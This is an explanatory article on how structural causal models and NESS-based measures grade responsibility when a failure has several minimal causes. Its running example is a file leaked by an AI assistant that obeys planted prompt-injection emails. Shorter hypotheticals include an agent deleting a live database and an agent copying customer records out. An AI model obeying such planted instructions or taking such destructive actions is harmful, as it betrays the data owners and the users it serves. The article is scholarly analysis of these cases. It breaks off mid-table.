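# Degrees of responsibility when one AI failure has many minimal causes

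## What does it mean for one failure to have several minimal causes?

A minimal cause of a failure is an explanation that would no longer explain the failure if any part of it were removed. Many failures have more than one. A data leak, for example, might be explained by a careless permission setting or by an AI assistant that followed a stranger's instructions, and either explanation could be true and complete on its own. Which explanation the investigators record matters a good deal, because people tend to repair the thing the investigators named and look for someone to answer for it.

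Philosophers, lawyers, reliability engineers and computer scientists have worked on such cases, and some have proposed numbers for how much each condition contributed. These cases arise easily with AI because many people shape what one system does. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes AI as a more severe form of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people and institutions are involved that it is very hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them.

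### Structural models and the but-for test

A structural model is the usual tool for stating exactly what caused what. It consists of variables and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, builds one for a forest fire. The variables Lightning, Match and Fire are each 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match is enough to start the fire, then Fire = Lightning or Match. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, then Fire = Lightning and Match. The equals sign works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. In the first case, setting Match to 1 makes Fire 1, but a fire that started some other way does not make Match 1.

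The modeller also decides what to take for granted. If the modeller leaves oxygen and dry wood in the background, they cannot count as causes, and neither can a campfire if the model has no variable for campfires. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength, because it moves the argument to people's real disagreement about which model better describes the world.

An intervention is a change that someone imposes on the model from outside. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had stayed at home, we replace the equation for Match with Match = 0, leave every other equation unchanged and compute Fire again. Lightning keeps its actual value because it doesn't depend on Match.

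This makes the but-for test easy to run. The test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, so we set the event's variable to 0, recompute, and check whether the outcome still occurs. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is appealing because, if the harm would have happened anyway, it is hard to see what difference the defendant made.

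Suppose lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, and either alone would have burned the forest. The forest would still burn if only one of them were removed, so neither is a but-for cause, and by that test the fire has no cause even though it has two. Similarly, when a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote is a but-for cause of the win, whereas in a 6–5 result all six winning votes are. Chockler and Halpern use this contrast in *Responsibility and Blame* to motivate their degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause.

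### How causes combine

Whether the but-for test works depends on how the causes of an outcome fit together.

In joint causation, several conditions are each necessary for the outcome but sufficient only together. For example, suppose a coding agent deletes a company's live database because it misread a request and because its password gave it permission to delete. Removing either condition would have saved the database, so the but-for test correctly identifies both as causes. Courts commonly hold each contributor to such a harm liable for all of it.

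In overdetermination, as in the forest-fire case, two or more sets of conditions, each sufficient for the outcome, are complete at once, so removing one would not prevent the failure. For example, two trading agents might place orders at the same instant, when either order alone would have crashed the share price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis, who popularized such theories, thought that people have no clear judgments about these cases and that the cases are therefore a poor test of any theory. Courts, however, universally hold both defendants liable when each was culpable and did enough to bring about the harm, despite the law's official but-for test. They also nearly always hold a culpable defendant liable when the other sufficient condition was a natural event such as an avalanche.

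Preemption looks similar but calls for a different verdict. In preemption, one process causes the outcome and cuts off another that would have caused it. For example, an agent wipes a server at noon that a faulty script would have wiped at one o'clock. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Nearly everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, even though neither throw passes the but-for test, since the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Courts also impose liability for the process that did the damage and not for the one it cut off.

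The same equation can describe both of these patterns. "The bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws" is true whether the rocks land together or one after the other. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a variable for each rock hitting the bottle, and Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. In this larger model, the two throws play different roles, and Billy's is no longer a cause.

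An omission is a failure to do something, such as a reviewer never opening the queue of alerts while an agent copies customer records to an outside server. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) quotes David Armstrong's view that omissions are not "part of the real driving force in nature". The but-for test also counts too many omissions as causes. If a gardener's failure to water the flowers killed them, then by that test so did the Queen's, since she could have watered them too. Most people count only the gardener's, presumably because watering was the gardener's job. Similarly, the law usually imposes liability for an omission only on someone with a special reason to act, such as having undertaken the task or caused the danger. In a structural model, a variable for "the reviewer did not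 look" works like any other, so whoever builds the model has to decide which omissions to include.

### The leaked file

The following example is simple enough to work through by hand, and it will serve for every measure discussed later. A company keeps a confidential file on a shared drive. It also runs an AI assistant that reads staff email and can fetch and send files. The file leaks to outsiders if either of two routes is open:

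- An administrator has left a sharing link to the file public (L).
- The assistant obeys instructions that it finds in emails (A), a weakness known as prompt injection, and at least one of three planted emails is in the inbox (E1, E2, E3), each telling the assistant to send the file out.

On the day in question all five conditions held, the assistant read the three emails together, and both routes delivered the file at the same moment. The equation is

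Leak = L or (A and (E1 or E2 or E3)).

The example uses simultaneous delivery to rule out preemption. If outsiders had downloaded the file through the link an hour before the assistant sent it, the equation would still be true, but it would be too coarse, like the simple equation for the bottle.

None of the five conditions passes the but-for test. If the link had been closed, the assistant would still have sent the file. If the assistant had ignored instructions in emails, the link would still have been public. If any one email had been deleted, the other two and the link would have remained. An investigator who relied on the test alone would have to report that the leak had no cause.

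One solution is to look for minimal sufficient sets. These are sets of actual conditions that together guarantee the failure, but would not if any member were removed. The public link guarantees a leak by itself, so {L} is one such set. No other minimal set can contain L, because its other members would be unnecessary. Without L, the leak needs A and an email for the assistant to obey, and one email is enough. That gives {A, E1}, {A, E2} and {A, E3}, so there are four minimal sufficient sets in all.

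The other way is to ask what would have stopped the leak. A minimal repair set is a set of actual conditions whose joint removal would have prevented the failure, where again every member is needed. Any repair has to remove L, since the link is enough on its own to cause the leak. It also has to block the assistant's route, either by removing A or by removing all three emails. The minimal repair sets are therefore {L, A} and {L, E1, E2, E3}. Removing L, A and E1 would also have worked, but that set isn't minimal because removing L and A is enough.

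| Condition | Who stands behind it | Minimal sufficient sets that contain it | Minimal repair sets that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: the link is public | The administrator | {L} | {L, A} and {L, E1, E2, E3} |
| A: the assistant obeys emails | The model's developer | {A, E1}, {A, E2}, {A, E3} | {L, A} |
| E1, E2, E3: the planted emails | Outside attackers | One each: {A, E1}, {A, E2}, {A, E3} | {L, E1, E2, E3} |

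A report that listed only {L} would be true, and so would one that listed only {A, E2}. The company would look to its administrator after reading the first, and to the developer and one of the attackers after reading the second. If it acted on only one report, the file could still get out. For example, if it closed the link and changed nothing else, the next planted email would get the file out again.

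### Why a repair has to touch every sufficient set

Every repair set must include at least one member of every sufficient set. If a repair misses a sufficient set entirely, all the conditions in that set remain in place, and they are enough for the leak. The repair set {L, A} includes L from {L} and A from each of the other three sufficient sets. The repair set {L, E1, E2, E3} includes L from {L} and a different email from each of the other three.

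Conversely, if a removal takes something from every sufficient set, no sufficient set remains whole, so nothing is left that could produce the leak. The minimal repair sets are therefore exactly the sets that include at least one member of every sufficient set and have no unnecessary members. Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets. The same method recovers the sufficient sets from the repair sets. To take something from both {L, A} and {L, E1, E2, E3}, one can pick either L alone or A and one email.

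All of this assumes that adding a fault never prevents a failure. That assumption holds in the leaked-file example, but not in a company where a third suspicious email would make the spam filter block the other two.

According to *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), Raymond Reiter first presented the relation in 1987, in work on diagnosing faulty systems. Reiter called the two kinds of set "conflicts" and "diagnoses". In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the same relation holds for the predictions of machine-learning models. A "why" explanation is a minimal set of input features that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are, and a "why not" explanation is a minimal set that one could change to get a different prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability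 in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the corollary that a feature belongs to some minimal explanation of one kind if and only if it belongs to some minimal explanation of the other. The two lists for the leaked file likewise contain the same five conditions and differ only in how they group them.

Engineers have long drawn failures like this as fault trees, diagrams that break a system failure down into combinations of component failures. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) turns such trees into structural models. Its example is a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish when somebody watching an underwater camera rings a bell. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. This is the same structure as the leaked file example, with one email instead of three. If all three failures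 occur, the minimal sufficient sets are {electricity} and {public, operator}, and the minimal repair sets are {electricity, public} and {electricity, operator}.

The vocabulary in this literature is confusing. Fault-tree engineers call a minimal sufficient set a "minimal cut set", or MCS, while logicians use MCS for "minimal correction set", which is a repair set. The word "cause" is also ambiguous. Engineers usually look for causes in the minimal sufficient sets, but Caltais and colleagues show that under a well-known definition of causation, the modified version of Halpern and Judea Pearl's, the causes of a fault-tree failure are its minimal repair sets.

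Finding the sets by eye is also less reliable than it looks. For the lock, Caltais and colleagues give {public, operator} as a cause under the modified definition when all three failures have occurred, but removing those two leaves the electricity off and the lock shut. Ignatiev and colleagues have a small example in which a user reads a book if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For a short book that meets both of the other conditions, they find a single "why" explanation "by inspection", {short, new}, but {short, known author} is another. Checking one list against the other catches both mistakes.

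The relation also explains why the but-for test failed. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) concerns database answers, which hold as long as at least one minimal sufficient set of stored facts remains. A fact is a cause of the answer if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and a but-for cause only if it belongs to every one. The leaked-file example has no but-for cause, because even A, which comes closest, belongs to only three of the four sets.

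One failure can have a very large number of minimal causes. The same paper describes a network in which a connection runs from start to finish through a series of stages, with two alternative points at each. With ten stages, the network has only 40 links but 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, one for every route. Cutting the two links that leave the starting point breaks every route. The number of minimal causes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a failure is to prevent.

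### Several causes, or one unknown cause

A failure with several causes is easy to confuse with a failure whose single cause is still unknown. An investigator might write "the link or the assistant leaked the file" in either case and mean different things.

In the original example, the logs are complete, both routes delivered the file, and all four sufficient sets are facts about what happened, so more forensic work would not shorten the list. If only one route had delivered the file and the logs had been lost, the investigator might give each route a probability of one half, and a recovered log could change one probability to 1 and the other to 0. But it would be a mistake to call the link "50 per cent likely" to be the cause in the original example, because it is certain that the link and the assistant were each a sufficient route to the leak.

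Halpern separates uncertainty about how the world works (does smoking cause cancer?) from uncertainty about the facts of the case (did this patient smoke?). For the leaked file, an investigator might doubt whether the assistant obeys planted instructions, or whether a planted email was in the inbox. Either doubt can arise alongside overdetermination, and the investigator may well have both.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

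The word "responsible" has several meanings, and the sets worked out above bear directly only on the causal one. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish causal, moral and legal responsibility. To be causally responsible for an outcome is to be a cause of it, though not necessarily the only or most important one. To be morally responsible is to be its author in a sense that can justify moral sanction. To be legally responsible is to be liable to legal sanction for it.

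They hold that causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for both moral and legal responsibility. They identify causes with the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. All five conditions of the leak pass this test. They also hold that an AI system can be a cause but cannot be morally or legally responsible, so the table names the developer rather than the assistant for condition A.

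Chockler and Halpern deliberately define responsibility and blame without reference to intentions or alternative actions, but they accept that moral questions need both. The equation doesn't record that the attackers wanted the file to leak while the administrator may simply have forgotten about the link, because L and E1 are each just a variable with the value 1.

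## How does the Chockler–Halpern measure grade a cause?

The minimal sets show which conditions led to the leaked file, but not how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures this. It builds on a definition of causation that Halpern and Judea Pearl introduced in 2001, which applies the but-for test after allowing some other facts to change. For example, the forest fire would have depended on the lightning if the arsonist had stayed at home. The more facts have to change before the outcome depends on a cause, the lower that cause's degree of responsibility.

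### The original definition of a cause

The definition applies to a structural model together with the background facts that fix what actually happened. Let φ stand for the outcome and ¬φ for its absence. Let X be the variable under suspicion and x its actual value. An arrow marks an intervention, so [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold if somebody set X to x′. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is a cause of φ if three conditions hold:

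- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true.
- **AC2.** There is a way to split the model's variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that
  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and
  - (b) [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

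AC1 requires that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened. AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that the tester may set the variables in W to other values before showing that changing X removes the outcome.

AC2(b) limits that concession. The outcome must return when the tester restores X to its actual value and keeps the same changes to W. It must also still occur if the tester resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values. Z is supposed to contain the process that runs from X to the outcome, while W contains the remaining variables.

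AC3 removes irrelevant detail. Without it, "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" would be a cause of the broken bottle.

### Two rocks and one bottle

The rock-throwing example shows why AC2(b) is needed. In the simplest model, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws. To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we put Billy's throw in W and set it to 0. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and not otherwise, so her throw is a cause. The same argument with the names swapped makes Billy's throw a cause too, which is wrong if Suzy's rock landed first.

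The richer model, with its variable for each hit, has these equations:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and not (Suzy hits)
- Shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Both children threw, but only Suzy's rock hit. Suzy's throw passes the test as before. To test Billy's throw, we set Suzy's to 0. AC2(a) holds, because the bottle now breaks only if Billy throws. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to break even when "Billy hits" is returned to its actual value of 0. With Suzy not throwing and Billy's rock not hitting, the bottle stays whole, so AC2(b) fails. No other choice of Z and W makes Billy's throw a cause. This matches the reason most people would give for clearing Billy, that his rock never touched the bottle.

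Halpern concludes from this that, in general, anyone arguing that one process did the damage and another did not needs a model with a variable whose value depends on which process did it. In a shooting trial, that might be the side on which the bullet entered. Halpern also considers the shortcut of using a single variable with values such as "shattered as a result of Suzy's rock", but says this "borders on cheating", since it writes the answer into the model. For a leaked file, a legitimate variable might be whether outsiders already had the file when the assistant sent it, which an investigator could check in a download log.

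### Counting the changes

A condition that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must be changed from their actual values, across all ways of satisfying AC2.

In the 11–0 election, one voter's choice becomes decisive only after five others have switched sides, which makes the result 6–5. Four switches would not be enough, because the winner would lead 7–4 and would still win after losing one more vote. So k = 5, and each of the eleven voters has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the six winning voters have degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter has degree 1/501.

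The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6 and the six voters' degrees add up to 6, so the degrees are not shares of a whole. Halpern writes that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all".

In one of Halpern's examples, a hospital patient stays sick because the assigned doctor forgot to give the medicine, but any of the other 99 doctors could have given it. If the model has a variable for each doctor, each of the 100 omissions is a but-for cause with degree 1. If the modeller leaves out the other 99 doctors, the assigned doctor's omission is the only cause and still has degree 1.

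A degree of 1/2 therefore means that one other fact would have had to change for the outcome to depend on this one, not that someone is "half responsible". Whether another wrongdoer's involvement should lower anybody's responsibility is a separate dispute. What each person knew at the time affects only the degree of blame.

The degree has a more natural meaning in engineering, where Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance. Suppose a system works as long as at least one of three backup components works, and all three do. Each component then has degree 1/3 for the system's success, and the system can lose any two of them. If a component has degree 1, losing it alone would make the system fail.

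Suzy's degree is harder to settle than the voters'. In the simple model it is 1/2, because Billy's throw has to be removed first. In the richer model it is 1, because the tester can hold "Billy hits" at its actual value of 0, and whether the bottle shatters then depends on Suzy's throw without any change to the actual values. But this requires imagining that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If the modeller rules that out as unreasonable, the tester has to remove Billy's throw and Suzy's degree is again 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give 1/2 in their introduction and 1 in their worked example.

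Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) reports experimental evidence that the original formula qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Halpern adds that later experimenters found people also consider how many ways there are to reach a situation in which the event is decisive.

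### The modified definition

The original definition has a flaw that matters for AI failures, because it can count a weakness as a cause even when the weakness played no part. Suppose the link to the confidential file was public and the assistant was prone to obeying emails, but no planted email was in the inbox that day. The file leaked through the link alone, and the assistant did nothing. The original definition still counts the assistant's weakness as a cause, because if a tester closes the link and adds a planted email, the leak depends on whether the assistant obeys. Since that takes two changes, the weakness has degree 1/3.

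Mark Hopkins and Pearl found this problem in 2003, using a story with the same structure, in which one man loads a gun that nobody fires while another shoots the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl responded in 2005 with an updated definition, which requires the outcome to persist even when the tester makes only some of the changes to W. Closing the link without adding an email stops the leak, so the assistant's weakness fails the test and its degree is 0.

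A simpler solution came from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The tester may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and AC2 becomes:

- **AC2, modified.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and there are values x′ for X such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

Part (b) is no longer necessary, because W always keeps its actual value. However, X often has to be a set of conditions. When lightning and a match could each have burned the forest, neither passes the test alone, because the other would still burn it. The two pass together, so the cause is the set {lightning, match}, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". In the 11–0 election, any six of the votes form a cause. Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, because the tester can hold "Billy hits" at its actual value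 of 0, but Billy's throw is not part of any cause.

Halpern sees merit in each approach. The older versions count the lightning as a cause, which fits ordinary speech better. The modified version distinguishes a fire that needed both the lightning and the match, where each is a cause, from a fire that needed just one, where each is only part of a cause.

The degree of responsibility needs a new formula to match. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, set it at

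1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of conditions in the cause and |W| is the number of variables that the tester has to hold fixed. If a condition belongs to several causes, the one with the smallest total counts. Their example is a team plan that needs two tasks and fails because nobody did either. The cause is the pair of omissions, W is empty, and each omission has degree 1/2. If the plan had needed n tasks and nobody had done any of them, each omission would have degree 1/n.

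The two formulas often give the same number. Both assign degree 1 to a but-for cause. They also agree in cases like the leaked-file example, where yes-or-no faults directly determine the outcome, every fault in the model was present, and adding a fault never prevents the outcome. Under the original formula, k other changes make a condition decisive. Together with the condition itself, the k changed conditions form a minimal repair set of size k+1, which is a cause under the modified definition. Both formulas therefore give 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal repair set that contains the condition.

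The original and modified formulas can give different degrees when the tester has to hold something fixed. In the richer rock-throwing model, the original formula does not count holding "Billy hits" at 0, so Suzy's throw has degree 1. The modified formula counts it as one member of W, so her degree is 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) keeps the expression 1/(k+1) but takes k to be the size of the smallest W, which also gives Suzy 1/2. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility therefore has to say which version they used.

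### The degrees in the leaked-file example

The equation was Leak = L or (A and (E1 or E2 or E3)), and all five conditions held.

The leak depends on the public link (L) only if the assistant's route is blocked. Setting A to 0 blocks that route in one change, so k = 1 and the link's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

For the assistant's weakness (A), the other route to a leak is the link. Setting L to 0 is again one change, and the file then leaks only if the assistant obeys, so the degree is 1/2.

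For a single planted email (E1), three changes are needed: the link has to be closed and the other two emails removed, since either email alone would have been enough to trigger the assistant's failure. So k = 3 and the degree is 1/4. The same holds for E2 and E3.

The modified definition gives the same degrees, using the minimal repair sets {L, A} and {L, E1, E2, E3}. L belongs to both sets, but the smaller one determines its degree, so L and A each have degree 1/2. Each email belongs only to the set of four, so it has degree 1/4. The five degrees add up to 7/4.

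The measure improves on the but-for test here, since it finds five causes where that test found none. It also ranks the link and the assistant above any one email, which is sensible because deleting one email achieves very little unless someone makes three other changes.

### What happens when someone counts differently

Now suppose the modeller replaces the three emails with one variable, E, for "a planted email is present". The equation becomes Leak = L or (A and E). Only the link has to change before the leak depends on E, so E has degree 1/2, the same as the link and the assistant. Only the description of the incident has changed. If the modeller instead listed a hundred emails separately, each would have degree 1/101.

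The choice of description can also change the degree of responsibility of people who had nothing to do with the condition being described. Suppose the administrator had left both the link and the folder containing the file open to the public. An investigator could record one fault, "the file is publicly reachable", or two. If the report lists two, both must be removed before the assistant's weakness is decisive. The weakness's degree, and with it the developer's, then drops from 1/2 to 1/3 because of how the investigator counted the administrator's mistakes.

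Splitting a condition lowers degrees of responsibility when each part would have been enough on its own, but not when all the parts were needed. For example, if the assistant obeys emails only because its training was poor and nobody installed a filter, the modeller could replace A with those two conditions. Each would have degree 1/2, as A did, and the other degrees would not change.

The following table gives the degrees for several descriptions of the leak. Its last row adds a variable that the next paragraphs explain.

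| Description of the leak | Link or public access | Assistant | Planted emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate emails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 each |
| One variable for "a planted email is present" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three emails; public link and public folder listed separately | 1/3 each | 1/3 | 1/5 each |
| Three emails; extra variable for "the file goes out through the assistant alone" | 1 (original) or 1/2 (modified) | 0 | 0 |

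The last row adapts an example from Halpern's 2015 paper. It takes the forest fire in which lightning or a match was enough, and adds a variable for "the match starts the fire without any lightning". The forest now burns if there is lightning or if this new variable is 1, so it burns in the same circumstances as before. The new variable is actually 0, since there was lightning, and holding it at 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning alone. Under all three versions of the definition, the lightning is now the only cause, and the match isn't part of any cause.

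Halpern defends this result by arguing that a modeller who includes only that variable is showing interest in whether lightning caused the fire, and the match had no bearing on that. This defence is harder to accept when two parties dispute who let a file out, because adding one variable lowers the assistant's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 0 without changing the conditions for a leak.

The variable treats the assistant's route like Billy's rock, as something that counts only if the other route fails. That would be correct if outsiders had downloaded the file through the link an hour earlier. In the original example, both routes delivered the file at the same moment, so a plain variable for "the assistant sends the file" would have the value 1. Adding that plain variable does not change any degree in the table's first row.

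According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), adding variables along an existing path from cause to effect should make no difference, but adding variables that create a new path can. In the richer rock-throwing model, the new path runs from Suzy's throw through "Suzy hits" and "Billy hits" to the bottle. In the leak, it runs from the link to the assistant's route.

### Choosing the variables

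Even with a fixed list of variables, the degree depends on the values each variable can take. Halpern describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the smaller voter can never affect the result and has degree 0. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter becomes decisive once the larger one splits four to four. That changes one variable, so the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the smaller voter controlled one vote and the larger one a thousand.

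Halpern considers two remedies. One is to give each variable a weight, so that changing a large voter's mind counts as a bigger change than changing a small voter's, but somebody has to choose the weights. The other is to define a voter's degree as the fraction of possible changes that make that voter decisive. Three of the larger voter's eight possible changes would make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree would be 3/8.

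The same difficulty arises in Halpern's pollution example, where one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. The larger polluter is a but-for cause. Under the original definition, the smaller polluter has degree of responsibility 1/2 if the larger one could have dumped, for example, 50 kilograms, and degree 0 if the larger one could only have dumped 100 or nothing. Halpern notes that lawyers would typically want to call the smaller polluter a contributing cause, and asks whether that should depend on how much the larger one could have dumped.

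No author in this line of work claims to have a rule for choosing the correct variables. Chockler and Halpern observe that the equations for a problem are usually obvious, but the choice of variables may not be. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) accepts that the choice is partly subjective and that existing rules of thumb are not definitive.

The philosopher Ned Hall objected more strongly to such flexibility. Suppose A determines B, and D separately determines E. If we replace A with a variable that records only whether A and D agree, we need both that variable and D to determine B, so D counts as a cause of B. Hall called this "plainly silly", even for someone who thinks causal claims are always relative to a model.

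Halpern replies that the odd variable is a mistake only when it misdescribes how the result came about. If one pollster asks Betty how she will vote and another asks Edward, Edward's answer has no effect on what the office records for Betty. But if the first pollster learns only that Betty and Edward agree, the office needs Edward's answer to fill in Betty's, so Edward's answer is a cause of Betty's entry.

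There may also be no point at which to stop adding variables. Halpern proves that a verdict can switch between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often as the modeller adds more, even if each addition preserves every relation already in the model. The switching depends on new variables taking abnormal values. If the model also ranks situations by how normal they are, and the test for causation excludes situations less normal than the actual one, then an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but can never turn it back. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* argues that if the verdict stops changing as the model grows, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled.

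Critics doubt that this will be enough outside engineering. BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of that name, argues that a formula that works well for machines can clash with intuition in law and everyday life, where judgments vary with how people describe events. The three emails are an example. If three attackers acted independently, a report that merges their emails omits that no single one of them was needed. If one attacker sent three copies, or one filter rule would have blocked them all, a single variable describes the situation better.

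Halpern does say that, whichever variables the investigator chooses, it must make sense to intervene on each of them separately. For the emails, the investigator can check whether anyone could have removed one and left the others in place.

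## How do measures based on sufficient sets grade a cause?

The Chockler–Halpern measure grades a condition by how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on it. Measures based on sufficient sets leave the facts as they were and look at the sets of actual conditions that were enough for the outcome. A condition is a cause if at least one of those sets would not have been enough without it, and a larger cause if this is true of many of them. This way of identifying causes is the NESS test, which is useful where the but-for test finds no cause. Grading causes by the number of sets came much later.

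### From Mill to Wright

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the cause of an event is, strictly speaking, a whole set of conditions that are together enough to produce it, none of them unnecessary. People who call one condition "the cause" choose the one that matters for their purpose. According to Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, Mill assumed that only one such set would be complete in each case, which ruled out overdetermination.

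In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré first used such sets to identify the causes of a single event. The philosopher John Mackie, who knew their work, gave the idea its best-known philosophical form in 1965. His "INUS condition" is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The assistant's vulnerability to planted emails is one example. It could not have caused the leak by itself, but it was a necessary part of the set {A, E1}, which was sufficient to cause the leak but was not the only way it could have happened.

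From 1985 onwards, the legal scholar Richard Wright developed Hart and Honoré's version of the test into a general test for legal causation, under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Writers often credit Mackie with the whole test, but Wright and Puppe point out that Mackie used INUS conditions only to state general causal laws and kept the but-for test for particular events.

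The NESS test uses "necessary" in a weaker sense than the but-for test, which requires a condition to have been necessary for the outcome on that occasion. Under the NESS test, a condition only has to be necessary for one set to be sufficient, even if other sufficient sets were complete at the time. In the forest fire, for example, the lightning and the match both pass because each belongs to a sufficient set that doesn't include the other.

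### Three walkers and a tree trunk

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, illustrate the test with three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three lift it. No walker is sufficient alone, and none is necessary, because the other two could lift it without them. The but-for test therefore implies that nobody caused the rescue.

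Under the NESS test, we look for smaller groups that would have been enough. Any two of the walkers could have lifted the trunk, so there are three such pairs. Each walker belongs to two of them, and each pair would have failed if either member had been missing, so all three walkers are causes of the rescue.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the test:

- **Weak NESS.** The event belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.
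- **Strong NESS.** The event belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome, and every member of the set was necessary for it to be sufficient. In other words, the event belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

Suppose a child was picking up twigs nearby. The set {first walker, second walker, child} was enough for the rescue, but would not have been enough without the first walker. On the weak version, this set can be used as evidence that the first walker was a cause, but on the strong version it can't, because the child was unnecessary. The child is not a cause on either version.

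The two versions always agree as yes-or-no tests, so the choice between them matters only when we count sets. If a sufficient set would no longer be sufficient without a certain event, every minimal sufficient set inside it must contain that event. Otherwise, removing the event would leave the smaller set intact, and the larger set would still be sufficient.

### From a test to a degree

Braham and van Hees accept that a single causal contribution does not come in degrees. Suppose a committee needs 51 votes to pass a proposal, and two members with 35 and 20 votes pass it while everyone else votes against. The first member has more votes, but the proposal needs both, so neither is more of a cause than the other.

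They argue that the total of such contributions does have a size. Suppose the administrator had closed the link and only two planted emails had arrived. The file would then have leaked through the assistant, and the sufficient sets would be {A, E1}, {A, E2} and {A, E1, E2}. All three need A, the assistant's weakness. Only the first needs E1 and only the second needs E2, because the third set stays sufficient if either email is removed. The weakness therefore makes three contributions and each email makes one.

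To turn these counts into shares, Braham and van Hees divide each by the total. If Cᵢ is the number of sufficient sets of actual conditions in which condition i is necessary, its share is

βᵢ = Cᵢ / (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ).

In this small case, the assistant's weakness has a share of 3/5 and each email has 1/5. The shares always add up to 1, unlike the Chockler–Halpern degrees. Braham and van Hees wanted this so that people could compare the parties' contributions. They describe Chockler and Halpern's number as measuring the extent to which there are other causes.

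The formula comes from the study of voting power. The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if that voter left. Braham and van Hees treat each action that somebody took as a voter and each sufficient set as a winning coalition. They show that a person's share in causing an outcome equals the total power of that person's actions.

### The shares in the leaked-file example

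In the full example, Leak = L or (A and (E1 or E2 or E3)), and all five conditions held.

The public link (L) is necessary in a sufficient set if the set's other members would not have been enough to cause the leak. This is true of nine sets. In eight of them, the other members are any combination of the three emails, including none, without the assistant's weakness. In the ninth, the only other member is the weakness.

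A sufficient set needs the assistant's weakness (A) if it leaves out the link and contains at least one email. There are seven such sets, one for each way to choose one or more of the three emails.

A set needs E1 only if it includes the weakness and leaves out the link and the other two emails. Only {A, E1} qualifies. E2 and E3 likewise have one set each, so the total is 9 + 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 19.

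Under the strong version, we count only the four minimal sufficient sets, {L}, {A, E1}, {A, E2} and {A, E3}. The link belongs to one, the weakness to three and each email to one, for a total of seven memberships.

| Condition | Sets that need it (weak) | Share (weak) | Minimal sets that contain it (strong) | Share (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: the link is public | 9 | 9/19 | 1 | 1/7 |
| A: the assistant obeys emails | 7 | 7/19 | 3 | 3/7 |
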